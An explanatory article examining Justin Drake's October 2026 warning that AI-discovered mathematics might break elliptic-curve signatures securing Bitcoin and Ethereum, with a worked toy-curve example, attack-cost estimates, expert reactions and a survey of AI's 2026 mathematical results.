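# Justin Drake's argument that AI could break elliptic-curve cryptography within months

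## What do elliptic-curve signatures protect, and what keeps them secure?

Holders of bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, authorise payments with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). On 7 October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the non-profit Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum network, warned that mathematics done by artificial intelligence might break ECDSA before quantum computers do, in the worst case within months. His warning concerns a single mathematical problem, the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, because the signatures would no longer protect anything if someone found a fast way to solve it.

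The same problem also protects web traffic, encrypted messaging, software updates, electronic passports and remote logins to cloud servers, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group that Drake co-wrote. Cryptocurrencies stand out because they usually offer no way to reverse a fraudulent payment.

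### Keys, signatures and payments

A private key is a secret number, which a wallet program normally picks at random. The program uses it to compute a public key, which anyone may see. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard that specifies ECDSA, only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

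Suppose Alice wants to send ether to Bob. Her wallet writes out the payment, signs it with her private key and broadcasts the result. The computers that maintain the blockchain, the public ledger of all payments, check the signature before they record the transfer. *Ethereum accounts*, an introductory page on the Ethereum project's website, explains that without signatures a third person, Eve, could broadcast an order to move 5 ether from Alice's account to her own, and nobody could tell that Alice had not written it. Eve also can't reuse the signature from Alice's payment to Bob on a different order, because a signature fits only the message that Alice signed.

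This protection fails if Eve learns Alice's private key, because she can then sign any payment she likes and her signatures will pass the same checks as Alice's. Babbush and colleagues describe owning bitcoin as knowing the private key that matches the public key to which the coins are locked. A thief who derives the private key from the public key therefore doesn't need a password, access to the victim's computer or help from an exchange. On Ethereum the damage can go beyond one person's balance, because some accounts have administrative control over smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain and hold or issue assets. The private key to such an account may let a thief create new tokens or freeze other people's funds.

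### Arithmetic on a curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7. Bitcoin and Ethereum use this equation, on a curve named secp256k1. Much of the web uses a different curve, P-256. The coordinates are whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. On both curves p is a 256-bit number, about 78 decimal digits long. With p = 17, the curve has few enough points to list on a page.

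One can add two points of a curve to get a third, though the rule has little to do with adding their coordinates. On a drawn curve, take the straight line through the two points, find the third place where it meets the curve, and reflect that place in the horizontal axis. To add a point to itself, use the tangent. Modulo a prime there is no curve to draw, but the algebra still works. If m is the slope of the line, the sum of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is the point (x₃, y₃) with

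x₃ = m² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = m(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

The point G = (1, 5) lies on the toy curve because 5² = 25 and 1³ + 7 = 8 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Doubling G uses the tangent at G, whose slope is 3x²/2y, here 3/10. Modulo 17, 3/10 is the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 10, which is 2, since 20 = 17 + 3. So x₃ = 2² − 1 − 1 = 2 and y₃ = 2(1 − 2) − 5 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, giving 2G = (2, 10). Adding G again gives 3G = (5, 9), and once more gives 4G = (12, 1). The next multiples are (12, 16), (5, 8), (2, 7) and 8G = (1, 12). Then 9G is an extra "point at infinity" that acts as zero, so 10G is G again and the list repeats.

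In ECDSA, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point Q = dG. Computing Q from d is quick even when d is enormous, because one can double G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then add the multiples that sum to dG. A 256-bit d takes fewer than 512 additions, including doublings.

Recovering d from G and Q is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On the toy curve, anyone can solve it by reading down the list until (12, 1) appears in fourth place. On secp256k1, the list has roughly 10⁷⁷ entries, and no published shortcut comes close to making the search practical.

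The toy curve is also large enough to show a signature at work. Let Alice's private key be 4, so that her public key is Q = (12, 1). Signing uses arithmetic modulo 9, because the multiples of G repeat after nine. (Real curves have a prime number there, so that division always works; with 9 it works for the numbers below.)

1. Alice's wallet reduces the payment to a number z, say 3, and picks a one-time secret k, say 7.
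2. It computes kG = (2, 7) and keeps the first coordinate, r = 2.
3. It computes s = (z + rd)/k = (3 + 8)/7, which is 8 modulo 9. The signature is the pair (2, 8).
4. A stranger who wants to check it divides z and r by s, which gives 6 and 7, and computes 6G + 7Q. The answer is (2, 7), whose first coordinate equals r, so the signature is good.

The check succeeds because the equation in step 3 rearranges to k = z/s + (r/s)d, and multiplying both sides by G turns d into Q. The stranger can therefore check the signature without knowing the number 4. But anyone who worked out the 4 from (12, 1) could sign any other z.

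Thieves have stolen ECDSA keys before by exploiting careless handling of k. In 2013, some Android bitcoin wallets generated faulty random numbers and used the same k for two signatures, which is enough to calculate d. Programmers could fix that bug, but a fast solution to the discrete logarithm problem would work even against flawless software.

### What an attack costs

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits of security. In the definition used by NIST, the US standards institute, a scheme has S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work.

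A 256-bit curve is usually said to give 128 bits of security, because an attacker doesn't have to try every multiple of G. The standard attack, the rho method, steps through combinations of G and Q until two different combinations land on the same point, which gives an equation the attacker can solve for d. On a curve with n points, this takes about √n steps, for much the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. SafeCurves' *The rho method*, a 2013 page from a project that compares curves, puts the average at 0.886√n additions, or 2^127.8 for both secp256k1 and P-256.

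At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2^128 steps take about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. That rate is generous to the attacker, since each step is a point addition, which takes several multiplications of 256-bit numbers. An attacker who does a thousandth of the work has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. However, by SafeCurves' estimate, breaking a million keys together takes only about a thousand times as much work as breaking one.

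To recover a key within a week at the same rate, an attacker would need a method that takes about 2^79 steps, which is 49 bits less work than the standard attack. The word "break" causes confusion because people may use it for a much smaller improvement. A new method that removed 20 bits would be a major result, and many cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the method would still need some ten million years per key at this speed. It would weaken the curve without putting bitcoin at practical risk of theft, at least until somebody improved on it.

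The difficulty of the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a problem takes too long to solve. The evidence for it is mostly that able people have looked for faster methods and failed. Square-root attacks on discrete logarithms date from 1971, and according to SafeCurves, research over the next four decades cut the number of additions by less than a factor of two. O'Reilly's *The Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)*, a textbook chapter, also gives square-root methods as the fastest known for an arbitrary curve, though it notes faster ones for certain special curves. This record shows that a better method is not easy to find, but it doesn't rule one out.

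It also covers only published work. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the official advice that 256-bit curves are probably broken or weaker than people thought, but the agencies have not confirmed this.

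### Hash functions and hidden keys

The number z in the toy signature comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. Signing the fingerprint takes less work than signing the whole message. Blockchains also use hash functions to create addresses that can hide public keys, and this use matters more here.

An Ethereum address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key, so someone who knows only the address has no Q from which to work out d. Bitcoin's earliest payments, from 2009 and 2010, mostly recorded the recipient's full public key on the blockchain, and so do payments to the newest addresses, which begin with "bc1p". Payments to the common type of address that begins with "bc1q" record only a hash.

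This protection lasts until the owner spends. The network needs the public key to check a signature, so the first payment from an address reveals the key, leaving it exposed for any coins that remain there or arrive later. Bitcoin users can avoid this by moving everything to a new address each time they pay. This is awkward on Ethereum, where people keep one account for years and cannot change its key without abandoning the account. Owners can also reveal a public key without spending on a particular blockchain, for example by using the same key on another one. Babbush and colleagues count about 6.9 million bitcoin whose public keys are exposed.

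### Quantum and classical attacks

Until recently, nearly all the worry about ECDSA concerned quantum computers, which use quantum mechanics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor presented a quantum algorithm that solves this kind of problem. He proved in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that the number of steps grows only as a power of the length of the input. Longer elliptic-curve keys therefore hardly help against it. Moving from a 256-bit curve to a 1,024-bit one would increase the work required by the rho method from 2^128 steps to 2^512, but multiply the running time of Shor's algorithm by only about 64.

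No quantum computer is yet large enough to break elliptic-curve signatures with Shor's algorithm. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, the counterpart of ordinary bits, and physical qubits make so many errors that engineers must combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Babbush and colleagues estimate that 1,200 logical qubits, built from fewer than half a million physical ones, could recover a secp256k1 private key in about 23 minutes. A slightly larger design that did half the work in advance could finish about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin records a new block of payments every ten minutes on average, so a machine that fast could sometimes forge a rival payment while the real one was still waiting. Spending would then be unsafe even if the public key had been hidden until that payment.

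Q-Day is the popular name for the day a quantum computer can recover private keys in use. Drake accepted that definition in an interview with the podcast Bankless, *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025). He said that engineers could so far make roughly one logical qubit. His own date for Q-Day was 2032, and he put the probability at 1% at least and more likely in double digits. He added that the change might be gradual, because the first capable machines could take a week or a month to recover each key and so would be worth using only against the richest addresses.

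The machines for a classical attack, one that runs on ordinary computers, already exist in data centres full of graphics processors, but no public algorithm is anywhere near fast enough. Owners of coins could expect less warning of a classical attack than of a quantum one. Companies that build quantum computers must raise billions of dollars and solve a series of engineering problems, and outsiders can follow at least part of that work, although Babbush and colleagues think it conceivable that thefts on a blockchain, rather than an announcement, will reveal the first capable machine. Whoever found a fast enough classical algorithm could rent the hardware and start an attack the same day.

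## What did Drake say in October 2026, and how strong was the claim?

Drake posted his warning on X on 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model. Wise (2026) reports in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* that the post drew millions of views. Several reporters made the warning sound more certain than it was.

### The post of 7 October

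Drake began by calling on the blockchain industry to "calmly begin planning" for what he called bunker mode. He recommended a "controlled mass migration" of assets to fresh addresses, whose public keys remain hidden behind a hash, starting with the largest holders. Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, gives the exchange Binance, the broker Robinhood and the stablecoin issuer Tether as examples of such holders. Drake advised against rushing, which he said would do more harm than good, and described the plan as his "personal recommendation".

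He gave his reason for urging it in the sentence that the press picked up. "IMO", he wrote, "it is now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday". He added that the worst case was "in months not years".

Drake defined a break as "fast private key recovery" on hardware that already exists. He gave one week as an example of fast, and a large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) as an example of the hardware. Even a millionfold improvement on the standard attack, which many cryptographers would call a break, would fall far short of this definition.

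Drake later quantified the threshold, estimating that a large GPU cluster could attack a curve with about 60 bits of security, according to a 2 December EconoTimes report, *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*. Today's curves have about 128 bits, so an attack on them would have to require 2^68 (about 300 billion billion) times less computation. He didn't specify the size of the cluster or how long an attack could take and still count as fast, but these details matter little when the gap is 68 bits. Making the cluster a hundred times larger would add fewer than seven bits to the security level it could attack, and running it for a year instead of a week would add fewer than six.

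Drake advised people to hide their public keys, so he presumably had in mind an attack that works out the private key from the public key, which means solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. A flaw in how ECDSA builds signatures would be a different and narrower failure. Torpey notes that the warning was specifically about ECDSA, while Bitcoin's newer Taproot addresses use Schnorr signatures. But Taproot keys also lie on secp256k1, so a thief who could work out private keys from public ones could steal from both kinds of address.

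In Drake's scenario, an AI system would need to discover a much faster way to compute discrete logarithms only once. Somebody would then write an ordinary program that uses the method and run it on rented GPUs, with no AI involved in the theft itself. Drake was still describing attacks run on classical computers at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security*. Readers could easily miss the difference between finding the method and running it in the coverage. Wise, for instance, wrote of an "AI- or quantum-powered hacker". An AI company can train its models to refuse to attack wallets, but that wouldn't protect people once the method had leaked, because thieves would no longer need the models.

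Drake's evidence that such a discovery might be near came from mathematics in general. "Yesterday's OpenAI drop made it clear that mathematical superintelligence is upon us," he wrote, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Crypto Gurus Concerned AI Is Poised to Crack Blockchain Math*. Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond that of the best humans. Drake also predicted "weeks where centuries of mathematical progress happen", a play on an old saying about weeks in which decades happen. People have also credited him with saying "mathematical superintelligence is already here", but Tangermann's article, a secondary report that links to the post, has "upon us". That phrase can describe something still arriving, though Drake plainly thought there was already clear evidence of it.

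Because OpenAI's release and similar ones contained little about cryptography, Drake also suspected that the US government was keeping cryptographic results out of public view. "Backroom interventionism is my base case," he wrote.

Drake argued in the post that holders could safely leave bunker mode only with "post-AI cryptography", meaning schemes that would survive attack by AI mathematicians. He said he would push to speed up that part of Ethereum's development plan.

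### Drake's background and earlier forecasts

Drake has worked at the Ethereum Foundation on Ethereum's capacity, on consensus (how its computers agree on the state of the ledger), and more recently on protection against quantum computers. In 2025, soon after Ethereum's tenth anniversary, he published Lean Ethereum, a plan for the network's next decade. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, summarised its priorities as surviving anything, scaling everything and simplifying the core. In January 2026 he announced that the Foundation had formed a post-quantum team led by Thomas Coratger.

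The Google paper on quantum attacks that Drake co-wrote came out in March 2026. He and his co-authors withheld their key optimisations and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince readers that a method works without revealing it. Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032* reports that they did so after Google had engaged with the US government, and that Drake called this a first-of-its-kind act of academic censorship. His suspicion in October therefore had a basis in his own experience, as he wrote that he had "witnessed first-hand" the government censoring academic work on quantum attacks.

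Drake's forecasts for Q-Day became more pessimistic over the same period. In 2025 he said the chance of Q-Day by 2032 was probably in double digits. After the Google paper he raised it to 50%, and put the chance by 2030 at 10%. He cited the paper's tenfold improvement in running Shor's algorithm against elliptic curves, and a claim by the start-up Oratomic that a neutral-atom machine could run the algorithm with only 10,000 physical qubits. He called that figure "mind-bogglingly low", but concluded after a couple of hundred hours of reading that the technology was real.

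If Drake still held these numbers when he wrote the October post, he thought a quantum computer was unlikely to recover in-use keys before 2030. "Before qday" would then have given AI several years to find a classical attack. He gave no probability for the more alarming worst case of a few months.

Some critics brought up Drake's record. Wise wrote that Drake had spent months warning about a "supposedly imminent" quantum threat and had now escalated his rhetoric. Torpey made a similar remark about the quantum warnings, and added that Drake has routinely favoured Ethereum's approach and criticised Bitcoin's long-term security budget, the money that pays for the computers that secure its ledger. Torpey also called someone who replied to Drake "also not a cryptographer", implying that Drake isn't one either.

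The remarks are accurate but incomplete. Drake has advocated a rebuilt Ethereum for years, and an AI threat to elliptic curves is a reason to build it sooner, so readers may reasonably trust him less. But his quantum warnings can't yet be called false alarms, because the dates he gave have not arrived. The October warning also works poorly as an attack on Bitcoin, because Ethereum uses the same curve and its users, who reuse their accounts, are generally more exposed.

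### The steps of the argument

Drake did not number his reasons. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. AI is now better at mathematics than people are, and is improving very fast.
2. Hypotheses that experts trusted for a long time have fallen, so long trust is weaker protection than it used to be.
3. Elliptic curves have mathematical structure that an attacker might exploit, and hash functions have much less.
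4. AI companies have published many results but very little about cryptography, and the likeliest explanation is that somebody is holding results back.
5. It is therefore reasonable to prepare for a classical break of ECDSA, which in the worst case could come within months.

Drake supported his claim about AI's ability with results that OpenAI had published the day before and that anyone could inspect, though a day may not have been long enough to judge them. A list of solved problems also can't establish "superintelligence", because people choose which problems to try and which results to publish.

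Drake implied the point about fallen hypotheses more than he argued it. It matters because ECDSA depends on a hypothesis of the same kind. If AI can do centuries of mathematics in weeks, then decades of human failure to find a fast attack are weaker evidence that none exists. But this is only a reason to be less sure in general. To support his claim about elliptic curves, Drake needed a result that bears on the discrete logarithm problem, and his critics complained that he hadn't offered one.

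Drake mostly asserted that elliptic curves are easier to break than hash functions. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that this was conjecture. Drake's advice still depends on the claim, because moving coins behind a hash helps only if the hash function stays secure longer than the curve.

Drake supported the suspicion of secrecy with his account of the quantum results. That episode is evidence that officials sometimes intervene before publication, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's release, which came from a different company and concerned a different kind of mathematics. The lack of cryptographic results could also mean that the models found none, or that nobody asked them to look.

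None of this yields a date. The closest support for "months" is the prediction about centuries of progress in weeks, but it is weak support because nobody knows how much progress a fast discrete logarithm algorithm would take. It might take a single good idea, or no such algorithm might exist, in which case faster research would not produce one.

### A possibility or a prediction?

Drake hedged his sentence about ECDSA four times: "IMO", "reasonable to brace", "the possibility" and "in the worst case". Someone could agree with the whole sentence and still think the chance of a break within a year is 1% or much lower, because people brace for things they don't expect, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

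Suppose a hypothetical exchange keeps $1 billion at addresses with exposed keys, and moving it carefully to fresh addresses costs $100,000. If a break would cost the exchange the full $1 billion, the move is worth making once the chance of a break exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the staff hurry and have a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the coins by mistake, the expected cost of moving rises to about $1.1 million, and a break has to be about eleven times as likely to justify the move. With stakes like these, a threat can be likely enough to justify preparation but too unlikely to justify haste, which fits Drake's request for calm.

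Because the sentence is so cautious, it is very hard to prove wrong. If ECDSA is still intact in 2028, Drake will not have made a false forecast, because he did not forecast that it would fall. His Q-Day estimates are easier to test, since anyone can check in 2032 whether the event he rated at 50% has happened and judge him on it alongside his other forecasts. In the October sentence, Drake made one substantive claim about the evidence by using the word "now". He was saying that recent AI results had made preparation reasonable, or more reasonable than before. Someone who thinks those results have no bearing on elliptic curves can reject this claim without knowing whether a break will ever come.

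Drake hedged much less elsewhere in the post. He wrote that mathematical superintelligence "is upon us" and called government interference his "base case", which normally means the outcome a forecaster considers most likely. On a literal reading, he thought government interference was probable and a break of ECDSA was possible.

Several reporters made Drake's claim sound stronger than it was. Wise opened by reporting "a prediction that AI will 'break' elliptic curve cryptography within 'months'", and later wrote that Drake views the breakthrough as "essentially inevitable". This presents a possibility as a certainty and the worst case as the expected one. Tangermann's headline said AI was "poised to crack" blockchain mathematics, although Tangermann called the precise threat unclear in the article. Edison's headline, *AI Could Break Bitcoin in Months. Cryptographers Are Taking the Threat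 Seriously*, keeps the "could" but leaves out the worst case, though the article's summary mentions "no confirmed threat". Torpey stayed closest to the original, with a headline about a debate and Drake's full sentence quoted near the top.

Drake himself gave readers some reason to think he expected a break soon. He said that superintelligence had arrived, that the government was probably hiding results and that the world's largest exchanges should start moving their coins. He later became more specific, and by 1 December EconoTimes was reporting a risk window of 2027 to 2028. But a fair summary of his October claim is that a break within months was possible and worth preparing for.

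### First reactions

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, supported part of the warning on the same day. "I don't recommend anyone scramble to move their funds to new wallets today," he wrote. But he wanted people to take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously, and to rely less on cryptography that either quantum computers or AI might defeat. According to Tangermann, Buterin also argued that AI could eventually overtake quantum computers as the biggest threat. Drake had also warned against rushing, but he wanted the large holders to start a migration, whereas Buterin emphasized changing the cryptography.

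Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, worried about losing public-key cryptography, the whole family of methods that includes ECDSA. Without it, two computers that had never been in contact could not set up a private connection over the internet unless their owners had first shared a secret some other way.

Adam Back dismissed the post in one word, "fud-burger". FUD stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", and cryptocurrency traders use it for alarming talk they consider baseless. Back's opinion carries some weight because he is a cryptographer who invented hashcash, an early system that makes computers do work to prove good faith, and he runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream. But he gave no argument that anyone could assess. He also noted that he had used the term "bunker-mode" in 2019, about Bitcoin's security budget. Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter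 for *Bitcoin Magazine*, joked that only an Ethereum developer would call the ordinary Bitcoin habit of not reusing addresses "bunker-mode".

Rob Hamilton, chief executive of AnchorWatch, which stores and insures bitcoin, granted that the mathematics might fail but wanted to know which part of it was failing. He wrote that Drake had offered "a strict hypothetical", and said he would be worried by "meaningful progress on math related to ECDSA". He later asked which open problems would break ECDSA if somebody solved them, besides the obvious ones of the discrete logarithm problem itself and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. He thought AI had been answering well-defined questions, which is different from a general collapse of hardness assumptions.

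If no other open problem leads to a break, AI could solve hundreds of them without making private keys any easier to find. Someone would have to attack the discrete logarithm problem directly and succeed. Drake did not point to any public progress of that kind, but he suspected secrecy, which gave him an explanation for its absence, that the government might be keeping results quiet. Hamilton could not test that explanation from outside, because he would see no published progress on ECDSA whether results were being hidden or did not exist.

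## How good was AI at mathematics when he said it?

By 7 October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, most of them in papers OpenAI had released the day before. Drake concluded that "mathematical superintelligence" was upon us. The evidence supports him if the phrase means solving precisely stated problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians. It is less clear for other kinds of mathematical ability, though an attacker might not need them.

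### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups that each deal with roughly one open problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Press counts differ because some reporters counted papers and others counted problems, and OpenAI gave no total in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström was too generous when he wrote, the day after the announcement, that every paper solved a famous problem (*What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, 2026).

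The problems came from most areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. Other results were in number theory, group theory, topology and mathematical physics. Some are easy to state. For example, if someone paints every point of an infinite plane in one of five colours, two points exactly one unit apart must share a colour.

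One of the most admired results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of this function lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The proof implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that bound is about 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹².

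OpenAI checked many of the proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. People then need to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem, and for the zeta function result that statement is nine lines long. By 8 October OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in *The Verge*. Of the 719 remaining papers, 300 (about 42%) had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned in the repository that some of the rest "could have issues".

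An error in one paper could also affect others. A paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a program can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution, relies on two other papers in the release. One of these is about elliptic curves, but it concerns solutions in fractions rather than the arithmetic modulo a prime that cryptographers use, so it doesn't bear directly on ECDSA.

The results were cheap to produce. According to OpenAI, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. However, the zeta function proof did not come from the standard procedure.

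OpenAI reported progress on 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, and full solutions to about 6%. No human had solved any of these problems. If each failed attempt cost about as much as a success, the whole exercise cost between about $400,000 and $4 million.

### Two theorems and a faster algorithm

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles like this one. A thousand people each need a number from 0 to 99, and there is a long list of clues such as "Bob's number is Alice's plus 7", with the count starting again at 0 after 99. The aim is to satisfy as many clues as possible. If all the clues are consistent, this is easy, because you can give Alice any number, work out Bob's from it, then the numbers of everyone linked to Bob, and so on. If a few clues are wrong, the errors spread from person to person, and it becomes hard to know which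 clues to ignore.

Khot conjectured that no fast method can handle such errors. Suppose that 99% of the clues in one list can be true at the same time, but at most 1% in another can. Khot proposed that if the range of numbers is large enough, even telling these lists apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check. The conjecture makes the same claim for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

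OpenAI's model proved it. One consequence concerns splitting a network into two teams with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. More generally, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that for a range of optimisation problems, even a slight improvement on a standard technique is NP-hard.

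Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had always believed the conjecture, though many of her colleagues doubted it. She had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She texted him that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help.

L = BPL is a theorem about computers with very little memory. Such a computer can reread its input any number of times, but its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the input is a map with a million junctions, each junction's label takes 20 bits, and the computer can store only a few labels at a time. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve within this limit. BPL is the class it can solve if it can also make random choices and is allowed a small chance of error.

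Suppose the computer has to decide whether the map has a route from A to B, but can't keep a list of the junctions it has visited. It can start at A and take a random road at each junction, remembering only where it is and how many steps it has taken. If there is a route, a long enough walk will almost certainly reach B. Omer Reingold showed in 2005 how to solve this problem without random choices, and OpenAI's model proved that the same is possible for every problem in BPL. According to Aaronson, nobody had seriously doubted this, but a community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

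Neither theorem gives a faster way to attack anything. The Unique Games proof even gives computer scientists good reason to think that more tasks are hard. Drake's scenario requires a much faster algorithm, and the release did contain new algorithms.

One of them concerns Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n given numbers so that they add up to a target. Trying every selection takes 2^n steps. A method from 1974 takes about 2^(n/2), and nobody reduced that exponent for the hardest cases until OpenAI's model lowered it to 0.49n. With 256 numbers, the work falls from about 2^128 steps to about 2^125.4, a factor of six.

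Subset Sum is a different problem from the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, but the result shows that AI can get past a square-root barrier that people had failed to break for decades, and that doing so may save very little. A comparable improvement for 256-bit curves would barely reduce the distance to Drake's threshold of 60 bits. The release also included a method for multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, another famous barrier. Going by Aaronson's rough description of its speed, the method would save less than one part in a trillion on numbers a billion digits long.

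### From May to September

Mathematicians were still debating in the spring whether AI could produce an important result by itself. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at that distance. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of five, each such point has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² puts eight more points at the right distance. Erdős improved on this idea and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n.

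The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than Erdős thought possible. OpenAI noted that the proof's key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, which seems remote from points in a plane. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote in a commentary for OpenAI that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced autonomously, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Less than five months later, OpenAI released hundreds of results.

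Several counterexamples followed in July. The most famous was to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a map scales small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse it. Someone using Fable, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, listed other conjectures disproved the same month, including a 153-year-old one by James Clerk Maxwell.

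At the start of August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding the solutions would have cost about $200 per problem at the company's public prices. The computer scientist Henry Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he had admired the earlier results without being much affected by them. The August batch included a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

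The most expensive result came in September, when OpenAI's agents solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The agents proved that it can. A smooth force acting on a fluid that starts at rest can create a vortex that narrows and speeds up until the velocity grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explained that the question was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

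According to OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

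The agents worked out the proof, but OpenAI's staff still directed their work. The company began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It assigned agents to all the open Millennium problems and to some easier questions. About 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in some 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the new solution, and passed useful findings between groups.

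### How mathematicians received the October release

On 8 October the blog Proofs and Prompts began publishing short signed reactions from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field, and had expected this about a year later. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who produced one of the proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)).

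Many were unhappy about it. Henry Bradford worried that talented young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning to do research. Henry Wilton accused OpenAI of washing away the structures of the mathematical community for financial gain. He complained that it had named no authors, had not submitted the work to journals, and had not explained how it chose the problems or how often it failed. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempted problems partly answers the last complaint, but it doesn't show how hard a typical problem was.

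The Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, calling the release "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). OpenAI had said that it drew on the advice of an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The association replied that this group had opened its first statement by advising AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

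Aaronson thought mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but he called it "totally untenable" to ask the companies not to solve open problems. He argued that anyone is free to attempt a mathematical problem, and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers had similar models.

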